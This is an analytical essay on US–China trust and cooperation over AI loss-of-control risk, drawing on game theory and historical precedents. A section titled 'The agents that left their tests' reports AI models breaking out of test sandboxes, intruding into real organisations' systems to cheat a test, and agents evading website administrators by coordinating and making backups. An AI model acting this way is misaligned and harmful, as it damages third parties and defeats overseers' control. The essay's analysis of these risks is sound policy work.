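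In 2014 both countries responded to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. The United States sent about 2,800 troops, mostly to Liberia, to build treatment centres and carry supplies. China sent more than 1,000 medical workers during the epidemic and built a 100-bed centre in Liberia. The two countries worked largely in parallel, but both voted for a UN Security Council resolution that urged other governments to lift travel bans on the affected countries. This was a mild form of joint pressure, as the resolution threatened no penalty.

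Washington and Beijing then agreed to support a new disease-control agency for Africa, which opened in 2017. By 2020 they were quarrelling over China's offer to build the agency's headquarters. American officials warned that Beijing would use the building to collect Africans' genetic data.

The CDC's staff in China had meanwhile shrunk from about 47 when Trump took office in January 2017 to about 14 by early 2020, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak* reported that one of those who left, in July 2019, was an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease-control agency. Had she stayed, she might have heard about the new virus in Wuhan sooner than officials in Washington did. But local authorities in Wuhan were keeping information from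 Beijing too, so she might have learned little.

Covid-19 should have been an ideal shared danger, because it spread fast and obviously threatened both countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. Yet cooperation broke down within weeks. The Reuters journalist Taylor reported that on 25 February 2020 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, accused China of censoring doctors and journalists. In March, Trump began to call the coronavirus the "Chinese virus", a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US army had brought it to Wuhan, and Beijing expelled reporters from three American newspapers.

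The dispute over the virus's origins outlasted Trump's first term. Early in 2021 China refused to give a visiting WHO team the raw data on 174 of the first known cases. In July it rejected a second investigation, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, partly because outsiders never saw that evidence.

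Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO in July 2020, accusing it of deferring to China. Biden cancelled the withdrawal, Trump ordered another in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. In May 2025 the WHO's other members adopted a Pandemic Agreement to prevent another pandemic like Covid-19. The committee vote was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions. China supported the agreement, while the United States had left the negotiations. Members promise to improve surveillance and share vaccines more fairly, but the agreement gives the WHO no power to inspect laboratories or impose lockdowns. China also pledged $500 million to the WHO over five years, which made it look more responsible than the United States but did not oblige it to release the Wuhan data.

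### Why danger was not enough

The climate record is partly explained by the fact that the harm is slow and widely spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tonne of CO2 does $100 of damage, of which $12 falls on the United States and $15 on China. Washington would pay up to $12 to avoid a tonne on its own, and up to $24 if China then avoided one too, which is still far less than the $100 of damage. This difficulty may be smaller for AI, because a system that escaped human control might do much of its harm to whichever country was nearest, or to everyone at once. But a faster danger would not necessarily bring the two governments together, since Covid-19 spread quickly and drove them apart.

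An explanation based on blame fits the pandemic record better. Ebola started in neither country, so both could help without admitting fault. Covid-19 started in China, which gave Beijing a reason to hide the evidence and Trump a reason to keep raising the virus's origin. The United States also had different presidents during the two outbreaks, which may explain some of the difference. However, Beijing rejected the second investigation after Biden had taken office and rejoined the WHO.

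A serious AI accident would probably begin at an American or Chinese company, because they build the most capable systems. Like China in January 2020, the government responsible would want to understand the problem before telling anyone, so it might be reluctant to use the incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September when it was most needed. An accident at a third party's laboratory would be more like the Ebola outbreak, except that Liberia wanted foreign help and the laboratory's owners probably would not.

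Beijing's practice of tying cooperation to other disputes would apply to AI almost unchanged. In September 2021 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if desert surrounded it, according to China Daily (2021). Washington wanted to keep climate separate from trade and human rights, but Beijing did not. Beijing's suspension of climate talks in August 2022 followed from that policy. China's commerce ministry made a similar argument last month, when it said the American curbs on rented computing power departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Beijing might hesitate to suspend AI cooperation if it were frightened enough of the technology, but it suspended the climate talks even though it has called climate change one of the greatest threats to humanity.

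The United States left the Paris Agreement twice and tried twice to leave the WHO because its government changed, and none of these decisions had much to do with Taiwan. The prospect of another change also makes American commitments less credible between elections. During Biden's presidency, Asia Society noted that Beijing seriously doubted any American climate commitment would last, because the two parties disagreed so much. American opinion on AI divides less neatly by party, which may help, but a freeze would have to last much longer than any climate policy has so far.

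Compared with these earlier cases, AI looks worst on profit. China could cut emissions while selling solar panels, and its chemical exporters could gain from moving out of HFCs early. A freeze on AI would require both countries to give up something valuable, with no comparable product to sell instead. Fear of being left behind led India to accept limits on HFCs, but the same fear might keep countries out of a ban on advanced AI.

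## Could fear of losing control of AI make up for missing trust?

Fear of losing control of AI could make up for a lot of missing trust, but only if both governments felt it strongly and believed that neither could remove the danger alone. In 2026 Xi spoke about the danger more readily than Trump did, and neither government seems to have given up much because of it.

### What fear does to the threshold

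Let *L* be the loss a power expects from uncontrolled AI, meaning the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose that each power suffers this loss unless both police in earnest and restrain their own projects too. The loss then reduces the value of cheating (*T*), of mutual refusal (*P*) and of being cheated (*S*). Only mutual cooperation (*R*) escapes it. The trust threshold becomes

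$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{(R-T+L)+(P-S)}.$$

The danger lowers *P* and *S* equally, so the gap between them stays the same. But a country that cheats now suffers the loss too, which makes cheating less attractive. With the starting values (*R* = 10, *T* = 7, *P* = 4 and *S* = 0), the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.33 when *L* is 5, and to 0.15 when *L* is 20.

Fear can also lead a government that would otherwise cheat to cooperate. If Beijing valued cheating at 12 and joint enforcement at 10, it would cheat. But if it expected cheating to lead to harm from uncontrolled AI, and so valued cheating at only 7, it would do better to cooperate. If Washington knew this, it would trust Beijing more, and it would also need less trust.

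The result changes if one power can suppress the danger alone, because *L* then reduces only *P*. When *L* is 5, each power gets −1 if both refuse and 0 if it acts while its partner does nothing. Each would therefore rather act alone than see nothing done, so neither needs to trust the other.

The problem then becomes free-riding. If one power can do the whole job, the other gains little by helping, so *T* may well exceed *R*. Confidence in the partner now makes a power less willing to police. Suppose *T* is 12. When *L* is 5, a power will police only if it thinks the chance that its partner will do so is below one in three. When *L* is 20, it will police unless it is at least about 89 per cent sure that its partner will.

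| Who can remove the danger | Threshold at *L* = 5 | Threshold at *L* = 20 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only both powers together | 0.33 | 0.15 | Doubt about the partner |
| Either power alone | No trust needed | No trust needed | Each may leave the work to the other |
| Neither, even together | 0.57 | 0.57 | Policing does not reduce the danger |

Dealing with most of the danger from AI probably requires both powers. American and Chinese companies build the most capable systems, and neither government could close the other's laboratories without risking war. But Washington can do a lot about a data centre in Malaysia by withholding chips. Beijing can do much less alone, so it has some reason to leave that work to the Americans. Published models fit the last row of the table, because neither power can recall them.

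### What the two governments say

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had earlier posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In Shenzhen in November, he did concede that AI needs watching, according to Márquez (2026), in *Xi Jinping pide cooperar para mantener la IA “bajo control humano”*.

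Chinese official documents are more specific than Xi has been. In a safety framework issued in September 2024, a national standards committee warned that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, issued a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance, and neither requires a developer to stop a project.

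At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has also called AI a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. These statements show that experts in both countries can agree on what to fear, but they don't commit either government to anything.

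In Washington the concern is easier to find below the president. Kelly and colleagues point out that in April the *Wall Street Journal* described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems. These three American specialists were in China that month to discuss loss of control with researchers, officials and companies. They proposed, among other things, looking for signs of a runaway system the way intelligence agencies look for signs of a coming crisis. They argued that neither country could manage the risks alone, which is the assumption that makes fear so effective in the trust game. They had gone to China to make that case, so their optimism about the response deserves some caution.

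### The agents that left their tests

The danger became less theoretical on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability. After reaching the internet, they worked out that the AI company Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" and revealed that unauthorised message boards had been central to the break-in, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*.

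The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake had left the test machines connected, and the models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. One recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but then decided that everything was simulated. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found a fourth case by September.

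None of this was loss of control in the full sense, because people could still stop the models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said that OpenAI's agent did what it was asked to do, by cheating, and denied that it had run amok. That is fair, but the models still went much further than their developers intended. The incidents are good evidence that developers can fail to contain their models, but much weaker evidence that the models would resist being shut down.

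A case that China's Ministry of State Security publicised on 17 September comes closer to resistance. In May and June, AI agents from OpenAI reportedly took over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages, including advice on evading restrictions. When the site's administrators deleted pages, the agents warned one another and created backups, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). The ministry's concern is notable because it is probably hostile to foreign inspectors. But it gave up nothing by issuing the warning, which was about an American company's agents.

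The same is true of most official statements about human control. Beijing would have reason to make them even if it felt no fear, because they make China look responsible and put pressure on the country that is ahead. A government would give stronger evidence of fear if it stopped one of its own companies from building something valuable. China does make developers register and test their models, and Sheehan calls its AI regulations the most extensive in the world. But the early regulations were meant to control information online, and China's safeguards for AI agents are still emerging. Neither government appears to have halted a leading domestic project for fear of losing control of it.

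Companies have made bigger sacrifices than governments. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the experimental model involved and accepted slower research while it repaired its systems. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found signs of trouble. But both companies were protecting themselves, and neither stopped building more capable models.

### Would fear slow the race or speed it up?

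Fear may make a government hurry to build advanced AI. If Washington expects China to build a system that nobody can control, it may want to build a safer one first, and Beijing could reason the same way. The strength of this temptation depends on how much each government trusts its own laboratories.

Suppose *L* is 20, and a power considers building superintelligence in secret while its partner keeps the agreement. If the power's laboratory keeps control, it avoids the loss and wins an extra 10. Let *w* be the chance that it keeps control. Cheating is then worth

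$$7 + 10w - 20(1-w) = 30w - 13,$$

which beats the 10 from cooperating if *w* is above about 0.77. If winning were worth an extra 30 instead, a *w* of just over 0.46 would be enough. The power would then cheat even if it thought it more likely than not that it would lose control.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such a race defeats its own purpose. Governments would race because they believed superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if they are right, a rival has good reason to attack before the project is finished. Developers in a hurry are also more likely to lose control of it. Even success could concentrate enough power to undermine the democracy the project was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a problem of trust, in which each prefers joint restraint if it can rely on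 the other. The South China Morning Post article describes a similar danger, citing former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among those who think states might sabotage each other's projects for fear of being dominated.

This argument should persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence would be both decisive and hard to control. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive but controllable, and Trump's public remarks are closer to that view. He would still have to consider sabotage, but he might respond by protecting data centres better and racing harder.

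Fear is therefore more likely to slow the race if a government fears any superintelligence, including its own. A government that fears only its rival's superintelligence has a reason to speed up.

### When only one side is afraid

Suppose each government puts the chance of its partner's good faith at 0.4. If *L* is 20 for Beijing but 0 for Washington, Beijing would join because it needs a chance of only 0.15, but Washington needs 0.57 and would refuse. The less frightened government therefore decides whether there is an agreement, and it can demand something in return for taking part.

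Sheehan objects to that kind of deal. He says Washington should walk away if Beijing wants only to trade safety work for looser chip controls, because a government that makes its AI safer as a reluctant concession will not do it well. He is probably right about technical work that is hard to check. But applying his rule to everything would be a mistake, because offering something in return may be the only way to bring in a partner that is less afraid or further behind.

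The two governments may also expect the danger at different times. The article in the South China Morning Post proposes a conditional treaty, which would limit AI development only once models were close to posing global threats. A government that expected this within three years could sign alongside one that expected it in ten. A government that thought the danger was imaginary could sign too, because it would expect the limits never to apply.

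Under this plan, a network of national AI safety institutes would decide when a model was unsafe. The network did not include China when the article appeared, and the two powers might dispute any test result that required one of them to stop. Joint policing would also have to start quickly, perhaps by officials who had never worked together. The governments could prepare by agreeing on the tests and rehearsing the response, even if they did not fear the same thing at the same time.

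### Trusting one's own laboratories

Each government may be more afraid of the other's laboratories than of its own. Similarly, between two American companies, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's, and closer to a failure of the test arrangements than of the models. This distinction has some merit, because OpenAI's models broke out through an unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's had an open connection. But Anthropic was judging its own conduct, and governments may be at least as generous in judging their national companies.

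Sheehan expects each government to assume the worst about the other's safeguards if it knows nothing about them, which is partly why he wants them to talk about testing. He calls trust between the two powers unrealistic at this point, but also unnecessary, because each has its own reasons to make AI safer. The talks would make each side more confident that the other understands the risks, and neither would have to trust the other's intentions.

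An example supports Sheehan. Suppose each country's laboratories have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms both countries, and better safeguards would halve that chance. If neither country adopts the safeguards, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. If one does, the chance falls to 14.5 per cent, and if both do, to just under 10 per cent. Each country gains by adopting them even if the other does not, provided the burden on it is not too great.

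But this approach does little about third parties, because a reckless laboratory in another country would be no safer if American and Chinese companies all became more careful. Closing that laboratory might require both powers to act, and each would again have to judge whether the other was really trying.

### Afraid but unable to check

Fear would give each power a reason to police other countries' AI, but no way to see what the other was doing. It would still help, because a frightened government might accept inspections it would otherwise refuse.

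But fear can also make misplaced trust more damaging. In the formula, a power loses the same *L* whether its partner cheats it or both refuse. In practice, a power that trusted its partner might stop looking for runaway systems, or delay building defences against them. If this added 5 to the loss from being deceived, the threshold would be 0.53 when *L* is 5, barely below the original 0.57, and 0.28 when *L* is 20. Moderate fear would then do little to replace trust, though great fear would still help.

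### What a shared warning could change

An accident that frightened both governments at once would make up for some of these differences, and each would know that the other had seen it. If it raised *L* from 5 to 20 on both sides, the threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.15. The July incidents were a mild test of this idea, and both cooperation and blame followed.

When the two governments agreed on the AI incident channel in September, they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz reported that some people likened the AI channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The incidents may have helped bring about the AI channel, but the two sides had already agreed to hold an AI dialogue after their May summit. The channel also does not oblige either government to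 restrain a company.

The blame began sooner, on 22 July, when Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic the day after OpenAI's disclosure. A day later, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted a Chinese expert who said that the break-in had exposed flaws in America's closed approach to AI. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported that safeguards on American models had pushed Hugging Face to use a Chinese one, which raised fears that other customers would follow. The accident should have strengthened the case for caution, but it became an argument that safeguards lose business.

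Some of the same commentary also called for cooperation. Another expert in the Global Times article, Liu Dian of Fudan University, wanted the two countries to monitor and respond to risks together. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) criticized closed models but also called on countries to manage the risks together. Blame therefore does not have to rule out cooperation, at least when the harm is small.

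China's Ministry of State Security complained that the companies involved with the agents on the German wiki had reportedly noticed the behaviour within weeks but had not promptly disclosed the details. It said similar activity had appeared on another site within months. The incident channel could help only if companies noticed such events and told their governments. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company did not find it until late July. The two victims it had reached had not noticed anything either.

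As with Ebola, an accident that was neither power's fault would probably help cooperation most, but the two governments cannot count on one. The accident would have to be serious enough to change their policies and small enough to leave them time to act.

A larger accident at an American or Chinese company might look like an attack. Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intruder when OpenAI's staff made contact. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an attack by Washington using OpenAI as cover. The Americans could send the same apology in either case. To make it believable, they would probably have to let Chinese investigators examine OpenAI's records, and the investigators could also learn from them how to build or attack the company's systems.

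## How could each side prove its good faith?

Each side could show good faith by giving up something that a government planning to cheat would want to keep. International relations theorists call this a costly signal. Neither Washington nor Beijing sent a clear one on AI in 2026.

### When does a concession prove anything?

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one rival to start reducing tension without waiting for a treaty. Under his rules, reproduced in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a state should announce each conciliatory step publicly before taking it and invite a response. It should keep going for a long time even if the rival does nothing, but take bigger risks only as the rival reciprocates. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large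 enough to convince the adversary that something had changed.

Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, apparently without Osgood's plan in mind. He stopped American nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and five days later Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two sides agreed on a hotline within ten days of Kennedy's speech. But neither side gave up anything that would limit its later choices much. The thaw also did not extend to policing third parties, and that summer Khrushchev refused to help Harriman stop the Chinese bomb.

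A step that is safe enough for a sincere state to take on Osgood's advice is usually safe for a cheat too, which weakens it as evidence of good faith. Later theorists therefore concentrated on what a leader gives up or risks by sending a signal. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. A leader sinks costs by spending something up front, such as money to mobilise troops. A leader ties hands by making a commitment that people at home will punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though this also makes war more likely. An American president could tie his hands on AI by getting Congress to pass a cap on training. Xi would find that harder, because no Chinese court or election could punish him for ignoring a cap.

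Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that such signals can build trust if trustworthy states are willing to risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Suppose a sincere partner values joint policing at 10, while an exploiter, which wants trust only to abuse it, values being trusted at 4. If winning trust requires giving up something worth 6, the sincere partner still gains 4 overall, but the exploiter would lose 2 and refuses. Any concession worth between 4 and 10 would distinguish them. If the concession is worth only 2, both would make it, so it wouldn't show which one is sincere.

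In this example, both kinds of partner lose the same amount from the concession, which is often untrue. An honest government might lose 1 from an inspection, in exposed secrets, while a government with a forbidden project might lose 5 or more. The inspection would then distinguish the two even though the honest government lost very little.

The example no longer works if the exploiter has more to gain than the sincere partner. A government that hoped to build superintelligence in secret while its rival relaxed might value being trusted at 15, and would then make any concession that a sincere government would make. Signals are therefore more useful for an agreement about criminals or smuggled chips than for a freeze, unless inspections also make secret work difficult.

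### What Gorbachev gave up

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, failed in his first attempt to show good faith. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The halt lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, explain why Washington dismissed it as propaganda. Gorbachev had written to Ronald Reagan privately only a day before announcing the halt on television. American officials also remembered that Khrushchev had abandoned an earlier test halt in 1961. Above all, they thought the Soviets had rushed through their tests beforehand, while the United States was still developing new weapons. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". If so, a Soviet leader acting in bad faith could have stopped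 testing just as easily.

The Soviet Union gave up more in 1987 and 1988. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in December 1987, it destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States destroyed about 850. In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the last left a year later. Withdrawal partly served Soviet interests because it ended a damaging war, but it also left a client government to face its enemies without Soviet soldiers. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth of the total, and by 10,000 tanks.

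Reagan was largely convinced by then. When a reporter asked him in Moscow in May 1988 whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire, he said no. George H. W. Bush, who succeeded him in January 1989, was more cautious and told Gorbachev he would need "a little time" to review the issues. The National Security Archive, a group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, thinks his caution lost at least a year of arms reductions.

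The doubters had reasons to question Gorbachev's troop cuts. Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still outnumber NATO's afterward, and some of Bush's officials suspected a scheme to divide the alliance by winning over West Germans, according to the introduction to a National Intelligence Council memorandum on the withdrawals. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that Moscow was running short of recruits anyway and might dismiss construction workers instead of combat troops. Months before the speech, CIA analysts had seen a good chance that Moscow would cut defence spending unilaterally because the burden was hurting the economy, and a concession reveals less about a country's intentions when the country needs to make it anyway.

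Some of the promises were also impossible to check. In January 1989 Gorbachev said he would cut military spending by 14.2 per cent, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says* noted that Moscow had never published its military budget. That made the cut much harder to verify than the withdrawal of tanks from East Germany, which observers could see.

Late in 1989 Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending troops to save them. Kydd argues that concessions like this, which gave up something valuable, changed American minds. The case supports the theory a little less than it seems to, because losing Eastern Europe also weakened the Soviet Union. Washington had less to fear from Gorbachev by then, whatever he intended.

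### Why a sincere signal can fail

A rival may refuse to believe even a well-documented concession. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks openly and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. A senior Russian scholar cited by Bidgood and Revill said that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever proof they offered. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own program. The American renunciation was sincere but a fairly small sacrifice, since Nixon's advisers had judged that the weapons had little value for retaliation.

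People's existing opinions also affect how they read a signal. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which costly signals most changed the minds of Americans who needed the least reassurance, and so drove opinions further apart. The participants were ordinary citizens, not officials, but a similar reaction in Congress could leave a Chinese concession unanswered.

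The risk of being misread also makes a sincere government willing to concede less. If Beijing valued joint policing at 10 but had only an even chance of being believed, the expected value would be 5, and Beijing would refuse to give up something it valued at 6. Bidgood and Revill recommend telling the rival privately before making an announcement. Bush did this in 1991, when he sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before announcing large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons on television. Gorbachev replied with cuts within about a week. The two men knew each other well by then, so the telephone call may not have made much difference.

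A sincere leader can also lose power, as Gorbachev did in December 1991. Even if the leader stays, the state's interests may change. A China that is behind might honestly want joint limits on AI, then lose interest if it took the lead. No concession Beijing makes today can show what it would want then. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper on costly signals in AI by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, suggests a partial remedy. Some signals require continued effort, such as regularly accounting for the chips in data centres. If a government stopped doing this, its partner would have some warning.

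The most serious objection is that a convincing concession may be too dangerous to make. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the offensive realist argument that states must assume the worst about one another, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Other theorists reply that a peaceful state should always be able to find a concession large enough to be believed but small enough to risk.

Osgood's small steps could help. Three concessions that each give up 2 add up to 6, which is more than the exploiter in the earlier example would give up, and a sincere state could stop after the first if its rival took advantage. But the rival must withhold most of the benefits until the third step, or an exploiter could take them and leave. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* proposes that Washington and Beijing reassure each other gradually in this way, though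 it says volatile trade policy is likely to interfere.

### What the moves of 2026 revealed

| Move | What it cost | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Almost nothing so far | Readiness to admit an embarrassing failure |
| Exchange of testing methods | Little, and perhaps a net gain | Concern about dangerous abilities |
| American licences to sell H200 chips to China | Some of the American lead, in return for revenue | Willingness to let China narrow the gap |
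| American curbs on rented chips | Some risk to the trade truce | Determination to keep the lead |

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that American officials announced plans for the incident channel before Trump and Xi met in September, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump could agree to the channel despite his reluctance to add guardrails because it did not require any, so a government that planned to cheat would have agreed to it too.

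A side that meant to exploit the other would also want the planned exchange of testing methods. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to hold the talks, but it makes attending them poor evidence of good faith. A side would give better evidence by handing over a test that had exposed a serious weakness in its own models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, expects the two sides to begin by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

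Chip sales came closest to a real concession. In January the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for the H200 chip by default and began to consider each application, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). CNAS (2026) calculated that the rule's volume limit would let China buy up to 850,000 of the chips, with roughly ten times the computing power of Huawei's data centre in Horinger. Washington could not take the chips back after delivery, so the policy was harder to reverse than a promise to talk.

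But the sales also served American interests. The day after the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff linked to advanced chips (Mayer Brown, 2026), and CNAS assumed that Washington would approve only sales on which it could collect the 25 per cent. The official who announced the rule said it would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem". An American government that wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia might have allowed the same sales.

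Beijing seems to have read the offer that way, or at least acted as if it had. Chinese regulators had already steered state-backed buyers away from an earlier Nvidia chip, and they considered making companies buy Chinese processors alongside imported ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. Because Chinese companies ordered few H200s, Washington gave up much less computing power than the rule allowed and learned little about how Beijing would respond to a larger offer.

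Washington issued the November curbs on the day Trump left for Asia, at some risk to the trade truce, which showed how much it wanted to keep its lead. The curbs don't prove that it would cheat on an agreement about third parties. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have put off earlier restrictions on the Singaporean company Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If Lutnick did, the delay was a concession, but Beijing would have had to know about it to count it as one.

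China's own moves required no greater sacrifice. Its draft export controls might lose a few companies some business, but they mostly protect Chinese secrets. Blocking the release of a leading Chinese open-weight model would have been a much stronger signal of good faith.

### Signals from cheap to costly

Reporting its own incidents would be the easiest useful way for either country to show good faith, but only if those incidents might otherwise have stayed secret. OpenAI has disclosed that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. An official US warning to Beijing about that case would add little to what the company published.

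The United States had a more revealing opportunity to show good faith this spring. According to a CNN report that Wang Zhiyuan (2026) retold for the Chinese website Huxiu, an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst checked the claim and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. If Washington had told Beijing about the mistake before journalists did, it would have given its rival an embarrassing fact for no immediate gain.

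Opening a site to the rival is riskier, because inspectors may learn secrets. It is convincing only if the rival chooses the site, since a cheat would otherwise offer one with nothing to hide. When Reagan invited Soviet experts to watch a nuclear test in Nevada in 1985, the Soviet news agency called the invitation a distraction from a test ban. The two sides exchanged visits to test sites in 1988, and the joint experiments that followed helped both countries ratify two older treaties limiting the size of underground tests. But a visit to a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would not show how hard the host would press the Emirates or Russia over their AI.

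Each side could show its good faith most directly by stopping an AI project run by one of its own client states. Joint policing would require each power to do this repeatedly, so doing it once gives the other a sample of the behaviour it needs to predict. A partner that meant to exploit the agreement would also lose more by doing this than a sincere one. It wants the agreement to bind other countries' clients while its own keep working, so closing a client's project destroys part of what it hoped to gain. A sincere partner also loses money and goodwill, but it wanted the project to stop.

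Suppose Washington starts with a 0.4 probability that Beijing is acting in good faith. The table uses invented probabilities that each kind of government would agree to an American request.

| Request | Honest government agrees | Exploiter agrees | Trust if Beijing agrees | Trust if Beijing refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a hidden incident | 90% | 70% | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Open a site that Washington chooses | 60% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
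| Stop a client's project | 50% | 5% | 0.87 | 0.26 |

Only the second and third requests could lift trust above the starting threshold of 0.57. The first request, to report an accident, is still worth making because a government that refuses something so easy gives its rival a strong reason for suspicion. Refusing to stop a client is easier to excuse, since even an honest government might find stopping one too painful.

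A patron could fake this signal by closing a project that had already failed, much as Reagan thought Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing after finishing his tests. It could also copy the trained model before shutting down the data centre. The rival should therefore help choose the project, and inspectors should reach the site before the patron can empty it. Washington might name a Chinese-financed data centre in Malaysia, for example, and Beijing an American-supplied one in the Gulf. If the projects were of similar value, the two sides could more easily close them at about the same time, so neither would have to lose a client's goodwill before seeing whether the other would do the same.

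## Could the two powers divide the work so that less trust is needed?

Dividing the work would remove some of the reasons for mistrust, but each power would have to rely more on the other's willingness to discipline its own friends. The simplest division would give each an enforcement sphere, the set of third parties it is responsible for policing. Under a rule both had accepted, Washington might deal with a forbidden project in Japan and Beijing with one in Pakistan.

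Neither power would then need inspectors or hackers in the other's client states, so each could police with fewer tools that threatened its partner. They would also rarely have to explain to each other how they had found a project, because the government that found it would usually stop it itself. A patron may also be better informed about its own clients. Washington probably learned more from the CIA's informant inside Taiwan's nuclear program than it would have from a visiting inspector.

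Spheres would also avoid requests like Dwight Eisenhower's July 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow rejected the idea, known as Open Skies, within two weeks. McDonnell, who studied the case, advises governments to choose checks that catch cheating in time without becoming a way to gather intelligence. Spheres would prevent such intelligence gathering because the two powers would give up most of the checks.

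Dividing the work into spheres would make it easier for each power to be lenient with its own clients. In the starting case of the trust game, the threshold is 0.57. If keeping the partner out of one's own sphere protects enough secrets to raise the value of being cheated (*S*) from 0 to 2, the threshold falls to 0.40. But a partner that nobody checks can also gain more by sparing its clients. If this raises the value of cheating (*T*) from 7 to 8.5, the threshold returns to 0.57, and if *T* rises to 9, it reaches 0.67. With these invented numbers, spheres reduce the need for trust only if something still limits leniency.

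### Patrons that restrained their allies

The United States stopped South Korea from building a nuclear bomb in the 1970s. President Park Chung-hee had begun a weapons program after Richard Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 American troops. Park arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials held up financing for a nuclear power station and warned that buying the French plant would put the whole relationship at risk, including military protection. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

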